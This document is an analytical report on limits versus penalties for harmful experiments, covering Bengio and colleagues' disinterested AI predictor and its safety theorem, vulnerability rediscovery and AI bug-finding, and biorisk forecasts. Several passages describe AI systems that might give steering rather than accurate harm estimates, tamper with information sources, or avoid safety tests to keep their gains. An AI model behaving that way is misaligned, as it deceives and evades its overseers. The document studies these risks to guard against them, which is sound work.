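A limit also lets a regulator decide how much harm is tolerable without setting an exchange rate between nats and units of welfare in virology or in materials science. But raising the limit from 4 to 5 would admit both harmful tests of the treatment, so the regulator still has to judge whether experiments of that kind are worth their harm. The regulator makes this judgment once, without seeing what any particular experiment offers.

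A limit is simple, but it blocks some experiments that would do more good than harm. If the treatment mattered more and the perfect public test brought a benefit of 9 instead of 3, its net value would be 4, but a limit of 4 on harm would still block it because its harm is 5.

The third argument is that an AI rewarded during training for reducing harm might learn to give harm estimates that steer people instead of accurate ones. A filter can use a predictor that has no preference about what happens.

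### Keeping consequences out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context, and its training pushes these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. The training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers.

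The predictor can still forecast consequences, such as how likely an attacker is to use the virus result, and training would correct that estimate if the data did not support it. But training would not favour a predictor for giving answers that led to fewer attacks, or to more. Developers may record what happens after they release an answer, but may use that record only as ordinary data for a later training run.

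Mathematically, the requirement is that training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, for any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a marker starts at zero and moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences its next step. Left and right are mirror images. If a predictor has the same symmetry and its forecasts pull the marker towards +5 on one side, they must pull it equally towards −5 on the other, so they cannot steer it to +5 from everywhere. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden aims, but the forecasts could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image.

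The guardrail in this design compares two forecasts of the probability p of a harmful event, one if an answer is released and one if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold amount. For an experiment, the equivalent baseline is the forecast if the experiment is not run, as in the hazard function.

However, log-odds measure relative changes. With a threshold of 0.6, the guardrail would block a proposal that raised the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. It would allow one that raised the probability from 20% to 30%, an increase of 0.54. If the harm would be equally bad in both cases, the second proposal adds 100,000 times as much expected harm. A limit on added expected harm would work better for choosing experiments.

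### What the theorem proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount over the whole period of use. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share of each group after training is at most C × R, so the average over the groups is too.

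The argument therefore depends mostly on its assumptions. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure only gives a sense of scale. The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, and tests can show that R is too large but cannot confirm that it is small.

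The safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor matched the honest posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. If 100 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of an event with an initial probability of one in 10,000, its probability would rise to 69%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. A laboratory would need a similar budget for experiments, since two tests that are harmless alone can together lead a misuser to act.

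The theorem offers limited reassurance about the virus test because it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. A single mistaken "safe" could let through an experiment whose result helps an attacker, even without thousands of errors that fit together. The theorem is evidence that the filter would not pursue aims of its own, but not that it would recognise every dangerous experiment. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies a separate theoretical result to the proposed experiment filter and concludes that even a filter more powerful than the generator may miss some dangerous proposals.

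### The generator already has an aim

Critics reply that the system still has preferences even when the predictor has none. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information as an agent would. A generator trained to find informative experiments does something like this, since its reward favours some proposals over others and people then carry out its proposals.

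Bengio and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2025, when they warned that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information gain and proposed excluding such tampering from the experiments it could consider. The interviewer Rob Wiblin later suggested that the Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had realised. Bengio agreed and said people had missed this partly because of how he had presented the idea.

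In the 2026 paper, the predictor must stay disinterested, so any agency goes into a separate "scaffold". This is code that calls the predictor, and people can read and audit its goals. *The Scientist AI*, from the research organisation LawZero, similarly describes a neutral estimator that checks a generator's output.

This answers the critics but weakens the third argument for a limit. If the aim belongs in the scaffold, a hazard penalty can go there too without giving the predictor a preference. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues let the scaffold compare the predicted harm of several acceptable candidates and choose the safest. A hazard penalty in the training of a learned generator would fit less well, because they want any learned component that selects tools to succeed by making predictions more accurate, not by producing particular effects in the world.

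### Are a limit and a penalty equivalent?

A limit can lead to a choice that no penalty would produce, whatever the value of λ. An example with three designs is enough to show this.

| Design | Information gain (nats) | Expected harm | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

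A limit of 4 rules out C, and the system then picks B because it is more informative than A. No value of λ leads to that choice, because B scores higher than A only if λ is below 0.075 (0.3/4) and higher than C only if λ is above 0.25 (0.5/2). With the penalised score, the system picks C until λ reaches 0.133 and A after that.

On a graph of gain against harm, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A system that ran C two-thirds of the time and A the rest would have the same average harm as B, 4, and would gain 0.733 nats on average instead of 0.5. A limit on average harm would permit this mixture, but a guardrail that checks each proposal would block C every time.

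The reverse holds for a fixed list of designs. If a penalised score picks some design, a limit set at that design's expected harm will pick it too, apart from ties. Any design within the limit that gained more information would do no more expected harm, so its score would have been higher. The two methods also agree when the choice is continuous and each extra unit of harm yields less information than the last. If a harm of h yielded √h nats, a limit of 4 and a λ of 0.25 would both lead to a harm of 4.

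Operations researchers have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. In chance-constrained programming, a planner looks for the best plan whose probability of breaking some requirement stays below a limit. In 1985, Jagannathan proposed a utility function for such problems, under which the value of information was non-negative, as it normally is. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objected that maximising this utility function was not equivalent to solving the original problem. Jagannathan's result therefore did not show that the value of information is also non-negative under a limit.

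### How a limit can reward ignorance

Suppose a laboratory must stop a line of work once the probability that it will cause serious harm passes 5%. The current estimate is 4%, and continuing is worth 6 to the laboratory. A free safety test would raise the estimate to 10% a third of the time and lower it to 1% otherwise. Because the laboratory would have to stop a third of the time, the test would reduce its expected value from 6 to 4, so it would give up as much as 2 to avoid the test.

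Society would want the test. If the harm to other people would be 120, the right limit is 5%, where the expected harm equals the benefit of 6. Without the test, the work has an expected net value of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. With the test, the work continues two-thirds of the time, with an expected net value of 4.8 when it does, so the average is 3.2. The test is therefore worth 2 to society and −2 to the laboratory.

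An AI system could have the same incentive. If the work consisted of further experiments worth 0.6 nats, the safety test would reduce their expected gain by 0.2 nats and yield only 0.022 nats about whether the work is harmful. A generator that scores one experiment at a time would not count the lost experiments, but a system that planned several steps ahead to maximise its total gain would avoid the test.

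This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the test can take away an action. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of a chance-constrained problem in which information has a negative value and perfect information is worse still. The laboratory's case can show the same pattern. With a perfect test, the work would stop in the 4% of cases where it is harmful, and the laboratory would lose 0.24. With a test that caught half of those cases and raised no false alarms, it would lose 0.12. These losses arise because the rule permits a 4% risk when nobody knows which cases are harmful, but forbids the work once a test shows that a case is harmful.

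Blau's example started a long dispute. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* went further and concluded that the method is seriously deficient for modeling decisions.

*Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) is a theoretical study of the same incentive in engineering. It considers a manager who must repair a structure when its probability of failure exceeds a legal limit, even if the manager would rather accept the risk. In the main example, a manager whose structure is below the limit would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid a free inspection.

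Information that barely changes the estimate can have an even larger effect. Suppose a repair costs 10, a failure would cost the manager 20, and the limit is 15%. Just below the limit, leaving the structure alone has an expected cost of 3. Just above it, the manager has to spend 10. A very weak inspection that is equally likely to move the estimate to either side of the limit makes the expected cost 6.5. A manager just below the limit would pay up to 3.5, or 35% of the repair cost, to avoid the inspection, and one just above it would pay as much to have it. Pozzi and colleagues obtain the same 35% in their example, and show that the amount can approach the whole cost of repair when the limit is close to zero.

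They also point to real incentives of this kind. The law usually punishes people more severely for knowingly exposing others to a risk (recklessness) than for negligence, so people may prefer not to know about a risk. They also cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. These cases suggest that the problem occurs in practice as well as in the mathematics, but they do not show how common it is.

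Pozzi and colleagues propose a smooth penalty as a remedy. If society charges the manager for the harm a failure would do to others, or subsidises repairs, the manager's expected cost no longer jumps at the limit. With the right charges, the manager chooses to repair at the same point as before, the limit becomes redundant, and free information cannot have a negative value. A laboratory that paid 120 times the probability of harm would stop at 5% without a limit and would value the safety test at 2, as society does.

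### Using a limit and a penalty together

A limit on its own also ignores any harm below it. With a limit of 4, a system would choose a design with a gain of 0.51 nats and a harm of 3.9 over a harmless one with a gain of 0.50. A penalty with a λ as small as 0.003 would reverse this choice. But with only a penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh a disaster. Using both makes sense if the penalty handles ordinary harms and the limit rules out extreme ones.

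The combination does not necessarily remove the incentive to avoid information, because expected payoffs still jump at the limit. Setting the limit well above the point where the penalty would stop most work helps. If the laboratory paid the full charge and the limit were 20%, the safety test could never trigger the limit, and the laboratory would want the result. If the limit must be strict, a regulator can require the safety test before the work begins, so the laboratory cannot gain by skipping it. Pozzi and colleagues note that building codes can require data collection in this way, but they expect that forcing people to buy information whenever its value under an official formula exceeds its cost would be controversial.

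A limit can also lead to a milder response than a ban. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a more recent version of the Scientist AI guardrail that estimates benefits as well as harms and uncertainty. Explicit criteria then determine whether an action goes ahead, needs more checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer alternative. If a review at 10% could find a safer version of the laboratory's work that was still worth 3, the laboratory's expected loss from taking the test would fall from 2 to 1.

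The penalty also reduces the number of dangerous proposals that the filter has to catch. In the earlier case, for every harmless design there are 1,000 as harmful as the perfect test of the treatment. Suppose the filter passes every harmless design and 1% of the harmful ones. If the generator samples by information gain alone, with T at 1, about 93% of the experiments that pass the filter are harmful. With λ at 1, about 9% are. This improvement depends on the two safeguards making different mistakes. If both rely on the same estimate of harm, a harmful design mistakenly estimated to be safe will avoid the penalty and pass the filter.

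## Would others learn the result, or find it anyway?

A penalty and a limit both require an estimate of how much harm a result would add, and much of the disagreement among the four views is about this estimate. The perfect test of the treatment has a net value of −2 if the second actor learns the result and 3 if only the agency does. Both figures assume that the second actor could not have found the result without the agency's test.

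Let L be the leak probability, the chance that the result reaches the second actor through publication, theft or carelessness. Let r be the probability of independent discovery, the chance that this actor would find the same result anyway. The test adds to misuse only if the result leaks to an actor who would not otherwise have had it. If leaks and independent discovery are unrelated, the chance of this is L(1 − r), and the net value of the test is

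3 − 5L(1 − r)

| Leak probability | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

If the result is certain to leak, the test is worth running if r is above 0.4. If the second actor has no chance of finding the result alone, the test is worth running if L is below 0.6. That limit on L would drop to 0.06 if misuse did ten times as much harm.

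Neither probability means much without a stated time period. With a 5% chance of a leak each year, L passes 0.6 in the eighteenth year. Independent discovery cancels only the harm that would come after it. If the second actor would have found the result in ten years, a leak today still allows ten extra years of misuse, so the formula understates the test's harm when r includes late discoveries.

### Whether to disclose a software flaw

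Security flaws in software are the best-measured case, because software makers often know who reported a flaw and when. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who is the first to find a flaw. This person can tell the software's maker, which will publish the flaw together with a fix, or can keep quiet. The comparison uses these quantities:

- Cpub is the cost of attacks after publication, when any attacker can exploit the flaw on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix.
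- Cpriv is the cost of attacks while only the attacker who found the flaw, and perhaps a few associates, know about it.
- p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw if the first finder keeps quiet.

Disclosure costs Cpub for certain. Silence costs nothing if no attacker finds the flaw. If one does, secret attacks cost Cpriv until a victim notices them and the maker publishes the flaw, which then adds Cpub. The expected cost of silence is p(Cpriv + Cpub), so disclosure reduces the cost of attacks only if

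p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

The break-even value of p is Cpub divided by (Cpriv + Cpub). If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, it is 0.5. If they do a quarter as much, it is 0.8, because disclosure then prevents less damage from secret attacks. Rescorla thought that secret attacks would probably do less damage than public ones, since large-scale attacks soon attract attention.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then at most the share of the program's flaws that people ever find. If searching were depleting a program's flaws, the rate of discovery should decline as the program ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear trend in any of them. Among 1,391 flaws grouped by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group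 showed a clear decline. Even a calculation that exaggerated the decline implied that half of the flaws would remain after about two and a half years.

If flaws are practically endless, p is close to zero, and disclosure mostly causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If attackers would eventually find every flaw, p is 1 and the condition holds, but silence still delays the harm. Rescorla calculated that disclosure would then be worthwhile only if Cpriv were at least 12% of Cpub with future costs discounted at 3% a year, or at least 52% with costs discounted at 12%. Rescorla doubted that secret attacks did even that much extra damage, and concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

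The conclusion applies to routine flaws of familiar types. Rescorla thought that research into new types of flaw might well be worthwhile. He also thought that faster patching would lower Cpub and strengthen the case for disclosure.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment replied in 2005, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, that independent discovery was too common to ignore. Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. For 14 of these, or 7.7%, Ozment confirmed that two or three people had reported the flaw independently. The count probably missed some cases, because it included only reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a fix, which usually took less than three months.

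Ozment also studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep a record of every change to the code. Two statistical models that fitted the data suggested that its supply of flaws was shrinking. Later work by Ozment and Stuart Schechter, with more data, confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower than first estimated.

Two studies in 2017 found different rates of rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 software flaws and found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct a first version that counted some reports generated automatically by Google's testing system, and repeat reports from the same person, as independent discoveries.

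The RAND Corporation studied a private group's collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would discover one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. Herr and Ablon (2017) point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period chosen.

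Rescorla's condition shows how much secret attacks would have to cost for disclosure to help at each of these rates:

| Flaws | Share found again | Cpriv needed for disclosure to help |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% while Microsoft prepared a fix | 12 times Cpub |
| Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7% | 6.9 times Cpub |
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% within a year | 16.5 times Cpub |

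Ozment was right that p is not negligible, but these rates are all well below a break-even value of 0.5. If the RAND rate stayed constant, p would take about 12 years to reach 0.5. The rates are also indirect evidence about attackers. The Microsoft and browser studies count only people who reported flaws to the makers. This includes some people who pose no danger and leaves out attackers who kept their discoveries secret.

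An average can also hide large differences between flaws. According to Ozment, people don't search for flaws at random. They use similar tools, concentrate on the parts of a program that matter most for security, and look for more flaws of a type that has just become known. In three months of 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in software for processing images. An average p of 12.5% could mean that every flaw has a 12.5% chance of rediscovery, or that a quarter of flaws have a 50% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, the finder should treat an obvious flaw very differently from an obscure one.

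### When AI systems search the same code

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, say that AI has made duplicate discoveries routine. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct. More than one person also reported the same flaw at least once a day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. At least one duplicate a day among five to ten reports implies a duplicate rate of at least 10%.

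Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, said that duplicate reports were arriving within a few days, before a fix was in place (greg k-h, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". The project now tells people to treat such flaws as public and report them straight to the relevant maintainers. According to its documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day.

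Maintainers see duplicate reports but cannot see how many flaws only one person has found and kept quiet about. A direct comparison of AI models suggests less overlap than the duplicates do. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the security company Echo had three models search three open-source projects. Of the 121 issues that survived checking, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports similarly little agreement between AI security tools.

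These figures depend on how many searchers there are, so they don't by themselves show that r is low. In Echo's data, when one model found an issue, any particular other model also found it about 16% of the time on average. If each further search had an independent 16% chance of finding the issue, three more would bring r to 41% and ten more to 83%. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software on one codebase and confirmed 265 security flaws. Only 14.3% of these were found by just one model.

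The calculation that treats searches as independent is too simple, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that an AI system had already discovered. In one version of the test, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Further searches by similar models might therefore find few more of the hardest flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95, but an attacker would not normally know which files to read.

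In *HoF-Bench*, most of the flaws that every model missed were in code written in C, a language common in basic infrastructure. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also found that models can miss hard flaws, even when told which file to examine. Of six flaws linked to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. But the result suggests that, until other systems catch up, a company with an unusually capable system should expect r to be lowest for the flaws that only its system can find.

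Cost also matters, because more attackers can afford a cheap search. In Echo's test, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run and Mythos cost $303, yet GLM-5.3 found some valid issues that Mythos missed.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 of the flaws publicly catalogued in 2026 to Anthropic, or roughly 0.5% of the year's total, which implies a total of around 88,000 by early November. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442. Most published flaws may do little harm, but if attackers keep exploiting the same share, twice as many published flaws will mean twice as many exploited.

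Disclosure protects people only if somebody supplies a fix and users install it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, uses Mythos to search for flaws in important software. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) publicized the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

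The comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the record covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, and leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Many findings also await review. As of October, people had checked about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Fixing has sped up elsewhere. The number of flaws fixed per Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026).

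AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them, but researchers disagree about how good the fixes are. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (David A. Wheeler, 2026) describes a study by the company 1Password in which AI fixed complex flaws completely, without materially changing how the program behaved, only 26% of the time. A later review found faults in the study's instructions to the models and calculated that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. The two figures measure different things, since a patch can stop one attack and still leave the flaw partly open or break something else.

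To include fixes in the treatment example, let k be the share of misuse that defenders can prevent once they know the result. If the result is public, the net value of the test is

5(r + k) − 2

Here k has the same weight as r, because defenders who know the result can also stop a misuser who would have found it alone. The test breaks even when r and k add up to 0.4. AI search increases r, but a growing backlog reduces k. If r rose from 0.13 to 0.40 while k fell by 0.27, the value of a public test would not change.

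Rescorla's condition changes in a similar way. A higher p favours disclosure, but slower fixing raises Cpub and therefore the break-even value of p. If Cpriv and Cpub start equal and Cpub doubles, the break-even value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This is a reason to tell maintainers first, although a private warning is less useful when others are likely to find the flaw within days.

### Why software is a poor guide to biology

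Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders can do with and without a publication. Attackers gain little from it if they could discover the same thing themselves or learn it from other attackers. They also gain little if they would not notice or understand it, or would still lack the resources to act on it. Defenders' gains depend on the same factors and on the defences available.

Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 people want to misuse a result, of whom 70 could not apply it and 5 could find it themselves. Publication makes a difference only to the other 25. An AI assistant may widen this zone by helping less capable people apply a published result, and may narrow it by helping more capable people discover the result themselves.

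The form of publication also affects L. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper without code or practical tools is harder for less capable attackers to use, although it may prompt others to build those tools. L can therefore be high for the general finding but low for the detailed method.

These factors often favour disclosure in software. Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers are more likely to independently find a software flaw than to independently make a scientific discovery, partly because there is a constant supply of flaws. Software fixes are also usually quicker to produce than vaccines. Suppose r is 0.1 in both fields, but software updates would prevent 80% of misuse and a vaccine only 10%. With the payoffs from the treatment example, the public result would be worth 2.5 in software and −1 in biology.

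Some knowledge helps attackers almost exclusively. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a design for a centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for a bomb, does not help anyone build a better shelter. Biology is more varied, and they accept that publication may be justified when scientists can develop an effective treatment in reasonable time. A rediscovery rate from Chrome or Linux is weak evidence about the virus test, because an attacker can search downloaded code for a few dollars, whereas repeating the test would require a laboratory and suitable skills. Even if the Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL rate of 12.7% applied, a public test with the treatment's payoffs and no defence would still be worth −1.4.

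### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside a common argument against withholding a result, that another group will soon publish it anyway. They suggest that researchers ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Shevlane and Dafoe still count the chance that attackers will discover the result themselves, since researchers cannot prevent that by agreeing not to publish.

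The usual way to evaluate a choice is to take other people's behaviour as given. Let q be the probability that another laboratory will publish the treatment result if the agency doesn't. The agency's public test then makes a difference only with probability 1 − q, so its net value is −2(1 − q). If q is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.2 instead of 2. But no value of q can make the test beneficial, because another laboratory's publication would bring the same benefits and harm. An attacker's independent discovery, by contrast, removes part of the harm that the agency would add but none of the benefit.

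The harm from publishing can therefore look negligible, and a small private reward may be enough to make a laboratory publish. Suppose ten laboratories could publish a result that would do 2 units of harm, and each values the credit at 0.3. The credit comes at the expense of rivals, so society gains nothing from it. Each laboratory thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the others will publish, so it expects its own publication to add only 0.2 units of harm. That is less than the value of the credit, so it publishes. If all ten reason this way, society loses 2 units. A rule that kept all ten from publishing would avoid the loss.

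The weakness of reasoning for the whole field is that some laboratories may not follow the rule. If each of ten laboratories independently had a 95% chance of obeying it, the chance that all ten obeyed would be 60%, and the expected saving would be 1.2. If each had an 80% chance, those figures would fall to 11% and about 0.2. If another laboratory has already published the result, withholding it prevents no harm and may delay defenders' work.

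Shevlane and Dafoe's rule best suits people whose decisions bind many researchers, such as funders, journals and regulators. It also suits the developer of an AI system that many laboratories use to choose experiments. Suppose the system discounts harm because another laboratory will probably run the same test. If that laboratory uses the same system, each copy discounts the harm of its own choice because of the choice it expects from the other. The developer can avoid this by leaving q out of the hazard function and keeping r. An individual researcher who doesn't influence others has more reason to consider q, but should still ask whether the publication would be harmful if nobody else published.

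### How well secrets keep

The policy of learning a result without publishing it depends on keeping L low. AI companies are already trying to do this with large numbers of software flaws. VulnCheck found that only 7,349 of the findings in Anthropic's record were public, leaving more than 30,000 that were not, though some of these may be harmless or mistaken.

How well an AI company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a poor measure of how well it can protect a result. Weights are very large files, but one message or overheard sentence may be enough to reveal which change to a virus makes it spread. An intruder who could read internal messages might learn that without access to the weights.

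Secrets can leak even from an organisation that specialises in keeping them. The Shadow Brokers leak made public several software flaws held by the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues considered five serious ones. Someone else had already found one of these, and the leak made the other four available to attackers. They warn that the implied rediscovery rate of 20% is unreliable, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock these five represent.

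## Can the harm from a result be estimated before the experiment?

How much misuse an experiment would add depends on the probability that its result leaks and the chance that someone else would discover it independently. The severity of that misuse has to be estimated separately, because penalties and limits both require a value of h(y) for each possible result before anyone has seen it.

Software security has decades of incident records, but biology has nothing similar. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the rate of attempted, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so forecasters have almost no past cases to reason from. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in biodefence, and people who can interpret an AI system's test scores.

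### Does science do more good than harm?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the good and harm of new knowledge from science as a whole, asking whether faster science is still desirable if it will soon allow small groups to engineer pandemics.

Clancy starts with a simplified case in which a dangerous period will begin when a child is born, and from then on everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year in an engineered pandemic. The child's parent can delay this period by a year by pausing science for a year. Without the pause, the child and a future grandchild each face one extra dangerous year, an expected loss of 2dU if each life is worth U. But the research would raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. These gains total 0.386%, so the pause is worthwhile only if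 2d is above 0.386%, which means d must be above about 0.2%.

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone in the world, now and in the future, with and without a one-year pause in all science. It makes these main assumptions:

- Research takes 74 years to benefit the average person. It takes 20 years to lead to new technology, which then takes another 54 to spread around the world.
- A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25% and accounts for 56% of a normal year's gain in life expectancy.
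- The dangerous period begins in 15 years, and the pause delays it by one year. An engineered pandemic would spread worldwide within months, so the harm can arrive long before the benefits.
- Each year, there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much, for example through advanced AI, that past trends are no longer a guide. The basic model assumes that the pause makes no difference after that.

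To estimate the size of the danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, debated one another and revised their answers. Clancy inferred the following annual risks from those answers. The return is how much good a dollar spent on science does, compared with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

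| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Annual risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 years | 95 years |

With no danger, the return would be 69. It falls to zero only when the extra annual risk of death reaches 0.13%, which is roughly the death toll of covid-19 in 2021 repeated every year. Both groups expected a far smaller risk, so the benefits of science far exceed the harms as long as civilisation survives.

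The last row of the table includes the loss of humanity's long-run future from extinction, measured in years of the present world's total welfare. On the experts' figures, a pause is better if that future is worth more than 95 such years. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 200 times as high. A simpler model of health raises both thresholds about fivefold, so the ratio between them stays about the same.

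The answer therefore depends on whose forecast one believes. The expert figures come from only 14 people, and Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts expected less risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds to unrelated disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an earlier exercise, the midpoints of experts' estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

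Later evidence weakens the case for this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's questions after they had resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The AI results matter here because AI could make biological attacks easier.

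Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right, but hesitates to combine such judgments into a single answer about something so far outside historical experience. Weighting the forecasts this way gives an average extinction risk of 0.0058% a year, 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and a pause becomes better if the future is worth more than about 500 years of present welfare. A forecast that is probably wrong can therefore still determine the result if the possible loss is large enough. Clancy also sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, and a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period. Leaving out the extinction risk in those cases raises the threshold to about 1,800 years.

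Clancy's result also describes average research, and Clancy makes an exception for fields with unusually obvious risks, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ranking experiments requires information about how they differ, which an average doesn't provide.

### Newer forecasts of epidemics

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

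The superforecasters gave similar answers this time. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about less extreme events. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biosecurity expert's probability was about four times the median superforecaster's for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, but 100 times for extinction. Estimates of h may therefore be more reliable for ordinary epidemics than for the worst cases, which matter most to a limit.

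The newer forecasts compare the risk with and without a new capability, as h(y) compares the harm with and without a result. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* expresses the difference in expected deaths. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

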